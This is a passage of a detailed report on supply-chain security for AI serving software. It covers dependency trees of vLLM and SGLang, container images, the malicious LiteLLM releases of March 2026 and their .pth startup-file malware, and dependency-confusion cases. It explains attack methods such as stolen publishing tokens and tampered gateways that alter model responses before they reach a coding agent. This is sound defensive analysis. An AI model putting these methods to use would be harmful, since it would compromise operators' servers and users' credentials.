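# Supply-chain security of AI serving software: dependencies, static binaries and container size

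## What software serves an AI model, and where can an attacker get in?

A trained AI model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights. To offer the model to users, an operator needs a program that loads the weights into a GPU (a chip that does many calculations at once), feeds in each user's text and returns the output. That program depends on other software for arithmetic, image decoding, networking and hardware access. The serving stack is all the software between the weights and the users, and in most deployments the operator wrote very little of it.

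Supply-chain security deals with how such code reaches an operator. It covers who wrote a component, who turned the source code into a runnable file, where the operator downloaded it from, and whether anyone altered it on the way.

### One request through the stack

The software company Red Hat (2026) traced a single prompt through a deployment on Amazon's cloud. The deployment ran on Kubernetes, a system that starts and connects containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines. It also used llm-d, an open-source project that spreads requests over several copies of a model.

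The prompt arrived at an Amazon load balancer and went on to the gateway. *LLMInferenceService Architecture Deep Dive*, from the documentation of the open-source serving project KServe, defines the gateway as the entry point for outside traffic. The gateway was Envoy, an open-source proxy configured by Istio, another open-source project. Envoy matched the web address, held the request and queried a scheduler for a destination. The scheduler chose among the running copies of the model based on the length of their queues and whether they had recently processed a similar opening text, and Envoy forwarded the prompt to the chosen copy. The scheduler's container images came from Red Hat's registry. Code from Amazon, the Envoy project and Red Hat had therefore handled the request before it reached the model.

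Other deployments use different routers or gateways, and small ones may have no gateway. vLLM, one of the most widely used serving engines, offers its own router, which its developers adapted from the code of another engine, SGLang. Many companies also run LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives their applications one address for models from many providers and holds the access keys for each provider.

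The serving engine sits behind the gateway, where it loads the model and answers requests. vLLM, one such engine, began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Red Hat (2025) describes its main contribution as better use of GPU memory, which lets one server answer more requests. The engine leaves much of the arithmetic to PyTorch, a machine-learning framework that Meta first released and a foundation now oversees. PyTorch's developers use C++ for the parts that must run fast and Python for the parts that programmers use directly. The codebase is large, and *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) found that it had grown by about 0.4 million lines a year on average.

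PyTorch in turn calls GPU libraries such as CUDA, cuDNN and cuBLAS, which contain routines for particular chips. Nvidia publishes most of them, largely as compiled files without source code. Each PyTorch release is built for particular versions of these libraries. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of them were not originally designed for machine learning, though almost any model that runs on a GPU now needs them.

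The lowest layer of software is the driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU. The operator must install it separately on the host, the machine that runs the containers, although NVIDIA notes that the host does not need the CUDA toolkit. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that a small program on the host runs after a container is created but before it starts. This program reads the container's configuration and calls a tool that injects the chosen GPU devices and their supporting files. Two servers with identical images can therefore run different driver code, and inspecting only the image will not reveal the difference.

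### Packages, libraries and images

Python developers get most components from a package index, a server that stores packages for download. The main one is PyPI. An installer such as pip fetches the package the developer named, then that package's dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. Packages usually come as wheels, which are archives that are ready to install. A simple tool's wheel may contain only readable Python, but the wheels for PyTorch and vLLM also contain compiled libraries. These libraries are machine code, which a reviewer can't easily check against the published source.

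A shared library is a separate file that programs load when they run, so an administrator can fix a flaw by replacing that file. Static linking instead copies the library's code into the program at build time. The result may be a single file that needs little else on the machine, but fixing a flaw in the library then means rebuilding the whole program, and the library no longer appears under its own name. Machine-learning systems mostly ship as shared libraries and Python packages, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers can also statically link the libraries in some systems, such as llama.cpp, a serving engine written in C and C++.

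A container image packages all of this into one file system, stored in layers. Someone making a PyTorch image typically starts from an existing Linux image and adds the framework on top, so the new image inherits whatever the publishers of the lower layers left in them. One official TensorFlow image that Zhang and colleagues examined had 39 layers and was 2.67 GB compressed.

Operators can refer to an image by tag or by digest, and the choice affects security. A tag is a label such as "v0.14.1" or "latest", and whoever controls the registry entry can move it to a different image. A digest is a hash of the image's content, so it can refer only to that content. The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* warns that if a tag moves, a cluster may run a mixture of old and new code. Under a common default setting, a machine that already holds an image under that tag does not download it again, while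 a new machine fetches whatever the tag now refers to. Kubernetes also assumes "latest" when an operator gives no tag. Using a digest fixes which image runs, but does not show whether that image is safe.

### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is a known flaw in a legitimate component. In February 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed one that let a stranger run commands on a server by sending it a video. The attacker first sends a malformed image that causes an error in Pillow, a Python imaging library, and vLLM returns the error text, which includes a memory address. Operating systems place data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. The leak cuts the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about 8, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-22778*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The attacker then sends a link to a video that overruns a buffer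 in a JPEG2000 decoder used by OpenCV and FFmpeg, two media libraries, which gives the attacker control of the program.

According to GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default vLLM installation required no login, and even on servers that required a key, one route let the attack through before the server checked it. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem. Companies that repackage vLLM had to issue their own fixes. NIST lists several Red Hat products as affected, and Red Hat was still adding advisories to the entry on June 29, almost five months after the disclosure.

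Flaws also exist outside the request path. Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* describes one in vLLM versions from 0.10.1 until 0.14.0. While loading a model, the engine could run Python code from the model's repository without checking the setting that operators use to allow such code. An attacker with some influence over the source of the server's model could exploit this without access to the server.

Attackers can also publish malicious code under a trusted name. They take over a publisher's account, or become the maintainer of a small package that larger ones need, and release malware as the next version. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework of security requirements for building and publishing software, gives the example of event-stream in its overview of attacks, *Supply chain threats*. The attacker controlled an innocuous dependency and published a malicious version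 with no matching change in the source code. The victims' own installers fetched and ran the code, so the attacker didn't need to find a programming mistake.

An attacker who tampers with software during build or distribution can corrupt the file that users receive without changing the developers' source code. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA also lists, the intruders put an implant on the build platform that added malicious behaviour to every build. Distribution is vulnerable too, as a researcher showed by setting up mirrors (copies) of several popular package registries that could have served altered packages. Reviewing source code does not catch this tampering because, according to SLSA, someone may change the code after the review and before it runs.

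To the person downloading, a stolen account and a corrupted build server look much the same, because both deliver a bad file under the right name. But how an attacker gets in matters when choosing a defence. Suppose that at 11:00 UTC on March 24, 2026 an operator is serving a video model with vLLM 0.14.0, behind LiteLLM 1.82.6, and has pinned both versions so that neither updates automatically. Attackers have just uploaded two malicious LiteLLM releases to PyPI, where, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they stayed for about 40 minutes. Pinning protects the operator from those releases, but it also keeps the video flaw in vLLM in place seven weeks after its disclosure. Upgrading both programs to the newest release at that moment would have closed the flaw but installed malware that steals credentials.

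A scanner that compares installed versions with the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities would have flagged vLLM 0.14.0, but a release that is twenty minutes old has no entry in the catalogue. Accepting only files signed by LiteLLM's official release pipeline would have stopped the March uploads, which appear to have bypassed the pipeline. It would not have stopped the malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21, which LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published".

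### What a compromised server exposes

How much an attacker gains depends on which layer they compromise. The serving engine has to read the weights to run the model, so malicious code inside the engine can read them too. In a deployment that Intel documents, for example, the vLLM containers load the weights from an attached storage volume. Stealing the weights does little harm if they are already public, but if a company has trained or adapted its own model, they may be the most valuable thing on the machine. The engine also handles every prompt and answer as readable text.

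A gateway like LiteLLM may hold no weights at all and still be the richer target. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, a report on a chain of flaws that turned a low-privilege user into an administrator able to run code on the host, lists what such an attacker could reach:

- the gateway's master key and its database login
- the keys for every model provider that the operator had configured
- credentials for any tools and agents connected through the gateway
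- all the prompts and responses passing through it

The keys in the database were encrypted, but the decryption key was on the same host. An attacker in that position can alter data as well as read it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Obsidian used an extension point built into LiteLLM to alter the responses of a normally behaving model before they reached Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

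Stolen cloud credentials can extend the damage beyond the server. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that within about four and a half hours of the upload of LiteLLM's October release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. The security company Wiz recognised the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. The hardware is also valuable to attackers. Wiz had earlier run decoy AI services for 90 days, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists cryptocurrency mining and credential theft among the attacks they recorded.

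Careful permissions can limit some of this. In Red Hat's deployment, the scheduler can look up the running copies of the model but cannot create, change or delete anything in the cluster. But it logs the response bodies that pass through it, so an intruder in the scheduler could probably still read users' conversations.

### Attack surface and auditability

A serving stack's attack surface and auditability matter throughout the rest of this report. NIST's glossary defines *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. In a serving stack, those points include the network ports, the code that parses incoming text, images and video, and the channels through which new software arrives. Auditability is how well someone can establish what software is present, where it came from and what it does.

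Whether an installed package adds to the attack surface depends on the kind of attack. The video flaw did not affect servers without a video model, even if the faulty decoder was installed, because no request could reach it. Malware in a package can run even if the server never uses that package, so every installed package adds to the risk. Microsoft's analysis of the October LiteLLM release, which Martin summarises, found that the malware was designed to run whenever Python started on the machine, whether or not the program used LiteLLM.

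Reducing the attack surface of serving software can also make it harder to audit. A serving engine built as one statically linked file, with a single open port and no Python installation around it, gives an attacker few places to start. But an auditor who wants to know which version of an image decoder is inside has no package records to read, and the decoder's code has merged with the rest. Without documents from whoever built the file, the auditor has to analyse the machine code. A large Python image has far more code to attack but is easier to audit, because most of its packages carry a name and a version number, and much of their source is readable in place. Some measures change only the attack surface or only auditability. For example, switching from tags to digests lets an operator identify exactly which image is running but doesn't fix any flaws in that image.

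## How many packages does a serving engine depend on, and who controls them?

A package's metadata on PyPI lists its direct dependencies. The further packages that those dependencies require are transitive dependencies. The direct list doesn't change after a release is published, but the full set of installed packages varies with the date, the machine and the options chosen, so a total count applies only to one installation.

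vLLM (2026) published a full direct list with version 0.21.0, and SGLang (2026) did so with version 0.5.23. PyPI Stats, a site that republishes package data, gives the list for an earlier SGLang release. Both engines have moved on since: IBM's *vllm versions* shows vLLM at 0.30.0, and SGLang has released 1.0.0, so today's lists may differ somewhat. For a complete installation, the closest public inventory is NVIDIA's *Package Index*, which covers the open-source software in a container image for serving gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

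| Software | Version and date | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.21.0, May 15, 2026 | direct dependencies | 69 |
| SGLang | 0.5.11, May 5, 2026 | direct dependencies | 66 |
| SGLang | 0.5.23, October 30, 2026 | direct dependencies, five of them only for some systems | 78 |
| NVIDIA's gpt-oss-120b image | list as of December 2025 | open-source Python packages, direct and transitive | 166 |
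| NVIDIA's gpt-oss-120b image | list as of December 2025 | Ubuntu system packages | 195 |

NVIDIA's list does not include vLLM or PyTorch. But 52 of its 166 Python packages are also direct dependencies of vLLM 0.21.0, so the image probably runs an earlier version of that engine. Most of the other 114 are probably transitive dependencies, though NVIDIA may have added some itself. This suggests that a full Python dependency tree is two to three times as long as the list of direct dependencies. The image also contains system packages, including a C compiler and an SSH server for remote logins.

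Published totals can differ because sources count different things. DepScope's *vllm* (2026), a page from a site that rates packages, gives 92 dependencies for vLLM 0.23.0 in June. That figure apparently includes packages that are installed only if an operator requests an optional feature.

llama.cpp does not fit this kind of count at all. Its server runs without Python, so it has no list of Python packages to read. Its developers keep copies of some outside code, such as an HTTP library and a JSON parser, in their own repository, and a build for Nvidia chips still needs Nvidia's libraries. Counting its PyPI dependencies would give zero and miss all of that code.

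### Why the tree grows

vLLM supports more than 200 model architectures, and they do not all cut text into tokens (the units a model reads) in the same way. The direct list therefore includes four packages that can do this job: tokenizers, sentencepiece, tiktoken and mistral_common. Another four, xgrammar, llguidance, outlines_core and lm-format-enforcer, can force a model's output into a set format such as JSON. A request normally needs only one package from each group, but every server gets all eight.

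Other packages handle images, video and sound. An operator who serves a text-only model still installs Pillow and OpenCV, two of the libraries involved in February's video flaw. vLLM also requires two packages for Prometheus and four for OpenTelemetry, both open-source systems that collect measurements from running software. It requires the client libraries of OpenAI and Anthropic as well, and its server offers interfaces compatible with those of both companies.

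Hardware adds packages in two ways. First, vLLM's list has 13 entries for GPU work, several of which supply competing versions of the same calculations, tuned for different chips or models. Second, supporting another manufacturer's chips means building a parallel stack. Red Hat (2026), which packages vLLM for six kinds of hardware, reports that pairing one version of PyTorch with one version of AMD's GPU software requires more than 25 compatible packages built from source. Most of this work falls to the people who build the packages, because a server with AMD chips does not also install Nvidia's set.

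SGLang's dependency list grew by 12 packages in under six months. Its developers dropped four and added 16, at least seven of which are for GPU calculations or for moving data between GPUs.

An optional dependency can also become a standard one. IBM's *vllm-0.21.0+cpuppc64le1 metadata and description* lists InstantTensor, which loads model weights, as an optional extra of vLLM 0.21.0. By September the developers had made it a standard dependency for Nvidia hardware, according to the release notes *v0.29.0*, although the engine uses it only if the operator turns it on. The same release also removed a video decoder and ten old model architectures.

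A single word in a package's metadata can add several indirect dependencies. vLLM requires "fastapi[standard]", which is the FastAPI web framework with its recommended extras. That is probably why NVIDIA's image contains two packages that vLLM doesn't list as direct dependencies: fastapi-cloud-cli, a command-line tool for a commercial hosting service, and sentry-sdk, the client for an outside error-reporting service. A later section covers how much of the installed code a server actually runs.

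### Who can put code on the server

Publishers are harder to count than packages. Eight packages on vLLM's dependency list come from three organisations: torch, torchaudio and torchvision from the PyTorch project; transformers and tokenizers from Hugging Face; and openai, openai-harmony and tiktoken from OpenAI.

Version 0.29.0 of vLLM alone contains work by 277 contributors, 91 of them new to the project. Contributors can propose changes, but maintainers decide which to accept, and even fewer people can publish a release. DepScope shows a single maintainer account for vLLM on PyPI and records that the project publishes with an API token, a stored secret that lets its holder upload files. Someone who stole such a token could publish a release without changing the source code. PyPI also offers Trusted Publishing, which accepts uploads from a named build service without a stored secret. Neither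 vLLM 0.29.0 nor SGLang 1.0.0 was published this way.

Package index operators can also influence which packages a server installs. SGLang's installation instructions have users add two indexes alongside PyPI, one run by SGLang and one by PyTorch. Anyone who controls either index can then supply packages to the server.

Using several indexes also creates confusion over names. Before version 0.22.1, vLLM's recipe for building its container image fetched a package called flashinfer-jit-cache from the FlashInfer project's own index but also let the installer look on PyPI. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. An attacker could have registered it without breaking into any existing publisher's account and offered a higher version number, and the installer might have chosen the attacker's package.

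None of the counts above fully covers build tools. Red Hat (2026) separates the packages a program needs to run from those needed to build it. The small library stevedore, for example, needs pbr to run, but building it from source also requires setuptools. A person who downloads the finished wheel may never install setuptools, yet setuptools ran on the publisher's machine and could have altered the wheel. Telling pip to compile every package locally does not fully solve this, because pip still downloads ready-made build tools, since building setuptools requires setuptools.

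### Known flaws in model repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (August 2025) examined code published for 52 open large language models (LLMs) in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They found 482 different packages in the code's import statements, including 94 that come with Python itself. They then collected 890 known flaws in those packages from a database run by the security company Snyk.

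Denial-of-service flaws, which let an attacker crash or stall a program, were the most common type, with 262 entries. Two kinds of memory error came next. Only 29 entries were for flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, but nine of those had the highest severity rating.

Half of the flaws had existed for more than 56.2 months before public disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Package developers had fixed about 69% of them before disclosure. Another 28% got a fix afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days, and the rest had none.

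These figures are limited evidence about serving engines. The web framework Django, the server-administration tool Ansible and TensorFlow account for 71% of the flaws, but none of them is a direct dependency of vLLM 0.21.0 or SGLang 0.5.23, or is included in NVIDIA's image. TensorFlow alone produced 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021. The 56-month median may therefore reflect the history of a few large projects more than that of a typical package. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the models' code ever called the faulty functions.

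Maintainers of only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change that addressed a security flaw. Of the 100 such changes, 79 upgraded a dependency. Half of these upgrades came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day figure covers only completed upgrades, and most repositories had none. Some of these projects accompany research papers, and their owners may have stopped maintaining them.

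Old versions were common as a result. Liu and colleagues checked 33 repositories with files listing the required versions (elsewhere the paper gives the number as 30), and 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Fixing an exact version helped only a little. Of the exact requirements, 19.8% specified a flawed version, while 28.5% of looser ones permitted one.

The study did not measure the depth of dependency trees, but *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did so for packages on PyPI and on npm, the main index for JavaScript. It found 404 trees with an average depth of 2.37 levels and a maximum of six, and about 80% had fewer than five packages. These figures exclude packages unrelated to LLMs, such as general-purpose networking libraries, so the trees in real installations are probably deeper and certainly larger.

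The more important result is that a lot of software relies on the same few packages. The five most connected packages averaged 1,282 dependents. A flaw in transformers, which both vLLM and SGLang require, could directly or indirectly affect more than 1,300 other packages.

### From package count to risk

A simple calculation makes long dependency lists look alarming. Suppose a server relies on n publishers, and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one publisher gets through the year safely is 0.999, and the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

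1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

For 40 publishers this comes to about 4%, and for 200 about 18%. The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption, since nobody has measured the true rate for these publishers. Treating the publishers as independent and alike is a bigger problem.

Publishers share tools, accounts and suppliers, so one attack can compromise many packages at once, even though sharing makes it less likely that any package is compromised if each publisher's own risk stays the same. If all 200 published through one account with a 0.1% chance of theft each year, the yearly chance of a compromise would be 0.1% rather than 18%, but a single theft would expose every package. vLLM 0.29.0 and SGLang 1.0.0 were both uploaded to PyPI with version 7.0.0 of twine, a common upload tool, so a malicious release of twine could have threatened both. The engines also share 39 direct dependencies, half of SGLang's list.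 An operator who keeps SGLang ready in case vLLM is compromised would get little protection if the malware was in one of those 39.

Some publishers are also more likely to be compromised than others. If one publisher in the 40-publisher example has a 5% yearly chance of compromise because it keeps an old upload token on a shared machine, the yearly chance that at least one publisher is compromised rises to about 8.6%. Removing 20 of the ordinary publishers lowers this only to 6.8%, while removing the careless one, or getting it to change its practices, brings it back below 4%.

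The package count doesn't measure privileges either. Python does not isolate packages from one another inside a running program. If vLLM loads tqdm, a package that draws progress bars, tqdm's code has the same access to weights and prompts as PyTorch's. The damage from a malicious package depends mainly on what the program that loads it can access. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes how the March release of LiteLLM, a single package, stole cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and database passwords. Running the gateway and the engine as separate programs with separate credentials limits such losses without removing any packages.

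An installer that builds a package from source runs build instructions written by the package's developers, which Red Hat describes as arbitrary Python code. Red Hat's build tool, Fromager, runs these instructions in a first stage with network access and can then compile the packages in a second stage without it. Installing a ready-made wheel avoids running the build instructions, but it does not stop malware that runs when Python starts, like the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0, released on October 21.

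Package count is a reasonable guide to the work of keeping a server up to date, because someone has to follow each package's releases and flaws, but it is a poor guide to the chance of a compromise. A project can raise its count by splitting its own code into more packages, or lower it by copying outside code into its repository, without much changing whom an operator has to trust. A better starting point is to list the accounts and indexes that can deliver code to each program, and the credentials and data that program can reach. By that measure, merging SGLang's four self-branded GPU packages into one would achieve little. If vLLM depended on plain FastAPI, as SGLang does, it would probably drop sentry-sdk, and an outside company's code would no longer run with access to the model.

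## How have attackers used packages to reach AI servers?

Attackers have mainly published malware as new releases of trusted packages or placed their own packages where an installer would mistake them for someone else's. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 used the first method and began with a program that LiteLLM's users never had to install.

### From a security scanner to a stolen token

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known flaws in code and container images. On March 19, 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the group also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A project that requested a particular version of trivy-action could then receive the attackers'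 code without changing anything itself.

The malicious components searched build machines, including their memory, for passwords and tokens. Over the next few days the attackers used these credentials to publish software under other people's names. A self-spreading program stole npm tokens and republished dozens of JavaScript packages. On March 23 the group reached the release process of Checkmarx, another security company, and on March 24 it attacked LiteLLM.

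*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three weaknesses that let the attackers in. Every step of the company's automated build shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. The vulnerability-scanning step also installed Trivy without fixing its version, so a compromised scanner could read publishing credentials it didn't need. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts more than 230 secrets that the scanning job could access.

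Nobody has shown publicly which run leaked the token. Boost Security found that every run in a sample of the scanning job's logs from March 19 to 24 had installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean version. It suggests that the malicious version more likely arrived as a direct download from GitHub or as a container image, perhaps on a developer's own machine. Dholakia and Jaff trace the theft to the scanning step, but describe this as their current understanding. The official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), also blames Trivy. The link to the Trivy attack is well supported, since TeamPCP later wrote its name across LiteLLM's GitHub pages, but the exact path is unconfirmed.

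### Two malicious releases, 13 minutes apart

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, and LiteLLM says no malicious code entered its main source branch.

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway code, so it ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Developers who used LiteLLM just as a library for calling models did not trigger it. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a startup file that ran whenever any Python program started in the same installation.

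Once running, the malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. It also installed a background service that could download more programs from the attackers. If it found a Kubernetes access token, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and start a privileged container on every machine, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes. One infected gateway could therefore also have given the attackers access to the machines that ran the serving engine. Published analyses list credentials, but not model weights, among the malware's targets, though a stolen cloud login may give access to a company's stored weights.

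### Discovery through a crash

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, had an old plugin that it describes as mostly deprecated. The plugin depended on LiteLLM without limiting the version, and one of the company's engineers, Callum McMahon, had it configured in the code editor Cursor. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of LiteLLM 1.82.8, Cursor tried to load the plugin, and a helper program automatically downloaded the newest LiteLLM, which contained the malware. The team's main project was safe because it used version 1.70.4 and allowed only versions below 1.77.3.

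A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data. That process read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. McMahon forced it to restart at 11:09.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the investigation McMahon then carried out with Claude Code. The agent's first explanation was a runaway loop in its own tools, and it described the encoded commands on the screen as normal. McMahon asked it to keep looking, and at 11:40 it found the startup file in the LiteLLM package. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated container, saw the same file and emailed PyPI's security team.

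Another user had opened a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. The attackers, who by then controlled the chief executive's GitHub account, closed it 61 minutes later. They also filled it with spam. Boost Security found that 293 of its 334 comments were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!", many posted from the accounts of real developers whose logins the attackers had probably stolen.

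PyPI received 13 reports through its malware button and quarantined the project, which stopped installers from fetching it. LiteLLM paused its releases, compared its earlier ones with the source code, and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on March 30. It is hard to say how long the malware would have gone unnoticed without the crash. FutureSearch believes the bug exposed the attack, and the early reports do centre on 1.82.8, the version with the bug. FutureSearch did not add 1.82.7 to its public warning until 12:30.

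### How long were the releases available?

Published figures for how long users were exposed to the compromised LiteLLM packages range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, because they all start at 10:39 but end at different points. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the quarantine at 11:25. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and telnyx gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. LiteLLM also tells anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 to check their systems.

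| Source | Where the period ends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, account of the incident | quarantine | about 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch, follow-up analysis | quarantine, given as 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | quarantine, which works out at about 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | quarantine, given as about 13:38 | about 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, advice to users | 16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

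The two shortest figures cannot be right, because McMahon downloaded the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI's figure fits that record closely. PyPI places the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 if the count starts at 10:39, and McMahon emailed PyPI in that minute. PyPI's timing also deserves more trust than Snyk's because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

The five-hour window includes the almost three hours between the quarantine and 16:00, by which time Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages. A company's own mirror or a machine's download cache could have kept supplying copies in the meantime. The longer window is therefore safer for an operator deciding which machines to check, while PyPI's two and a half hours is a better measure of how long the index served malware.

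The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, and PyPI counted over 119,000 in the full period. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Neither count measures the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and many copies of 1.82.7 probably never ran their malicious code.

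Three days later the same group published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services. PyPI automatically quarantined the package based on reports from trusted researchers, which took 3 hours and 42 minutes from the upload. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages that few people have reason to install, but a malicious version of a popular package is installed thousands of times before anyone looks at the file.

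### Why a package can run without being used

A Python package normally does nothing until a program loads, or imports, it. Startup files are an exception. Before Python runs a program, it runs a built-in module called site, which reads every file whose name ends in .pth in the folder that holds installed packages.

The files exist mainly to tell Python which other folders to search for packages. But if a line in one of them begins with the word "import", Python executes the whole line as code. In *PEP 829*, a proposal to change this mechanism, Warsaw (2026) calls the code execution a side effect of how Python's developers built the feature. Some legitimate packages rely on it to set themselves up.

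PyPI and FutureSearch say that the malware in 1.82.8 ran during installation. Boost Security says, more cautiously, that it ran in every Python process that started after installation. That is probably closer to what happened on most machines, because pip is itself a Python program and has already started when it copies the new file into place. The difference seldom helps a victim, because the next Python process on a build machine or server usually starts within seconds.

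The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 could run even on a server that never calls LiteLLM, a situation people tend to assume is safe. Suppose an operator adds a monitoring tool to a vLLM image, and the tool needs a library that depends on LiteLLM. If the server never calls LiteLLM, the malware in version 1.82.7 would not run, but the malware in 1.82.8 would run with vLLM's permissions each time the engine started, before vLLM's first line of code. This would happen however deep LiteLLM was in the dependency tree, and even if the monitoring tool was switched off.

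FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. The largest group, 1,388 packages, set a minimum version but no maximum. These figures don't measure actual installs that morning, and they exclude packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

The startup file affects only programs that share its installation folder. Running the gateway and the engine in separate containers therefore keeps a malicious gateway package out of the engine's Python processes, though not necessarily out of the cluster. Python's -S option skips the site module, but Python then no longer finds installed packages in the usual way, so few servers could run with it.

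Python's Steering Council has accepted Warsaw's proposal to narrow this mechanism, according to the discussion thread *PEP 829*. Python will stop executing lines in .pth files after three years of deprecation. A package that needs to run something at startup will have to name a function in a separate .start file. The function sits in an ordinary module, which people and scanners can read more easily, and anyone can list the .start files to see which packages run code at startup.

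The change will not stop a repeat of the March attack. An attacker who can publish a release can include a .start file in it, and Python's manual page *site — Site-specific configuration hook* confirms that the functions specified in such a file always run at startup, whether or not any program uses their module. Warsaw acknowledges that a malicious package can still run code this way. The change makes auditing easier and may later let an administrator choose which packages can run code at startup. Images built on older versions of Python will keep the old behaviour.

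### When an installer picks the wrong package

Dependency confusion works when an installer looks for a package on more than one index and an attacker can register the package's name on one of them. The installer treats the two packages as versions of the same package and may choose the attacker's.

In December 2022, some PyTorch users installed a malicious package that had the same name as one of PyTorch's own. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are early versions with the latest changes, needed a package called torchtriton that the project kept on its own index. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, and from December 25 to December 30, people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip got the PyPI copy instead of PyTorch's. It contained a program that gathered system details, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups.

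PyTorch's developers announced the attack on December 31. The malicious program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable releases, which did not need torchtriton, were safe. The developers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. The person behind the upload later claimed to be a security researcher who had meant no harm.

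Three and a half years later, vLLM's image recipe had the same kind of gap. It also let the installer look on PyPI for flashinfer-jit-cache, where nobody had yet registered that name. The installer, uv, by default stops at the first index that has a package of the right name, a rule its developers chose to prevent this attack. The recipe made the gap worse by turning that rule off for every package. NVD's *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* (2026) reports that it used a setting called "unsafe-best-match", which makes uv compare candidates from all the indexes.

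Code in an attacker's copy could have run as root, the account with full control, while the image was being built. Every server started from that image would then have carried the attacker's code, with access to prompts, keys and model data. This put at risk anyone who built images from this recipe and anyone who used those images. vLLM's developers fixed the problem in version 0.22.1, and the public entry appeared on June 22, 2026. No known attack used this weakness.

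The public CVE record rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 (high), based on an easy attack that needs no special privileges. Red Hat rates it 5.7 (moderate), on the assumption that the attack is difficult and needs high privileges, and notes that the flaw does not let anyone attack a running vLLM server. Some of Red Hat's own images include flashinfer-jit-cache, so the company put their build process up for review, but it has no evidence that any image it shipped was compromised.

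Both ratings are defensible because they suit different readers. An operator whose image is already built and clean faces no new danger from the flaw and can reasonably prioritize February's video flaw. The higher rating is more accurate for the people who build the official image, since one bad build would have reached everyone who downloaded it. OSV's list of affected versions is less helpful for determining who was exposed. It goes back to vLLM 0.1.0, apparently because the record gives no starting point, but the earliest versions almost certainly did not use the package.

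### A malicious release that missed

On May 11, 2026 the security company Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client library with which Python programs call the models of the French company Mistral AI. (It is separate from mistral_common, the text-cutting package that vLLM requires.)

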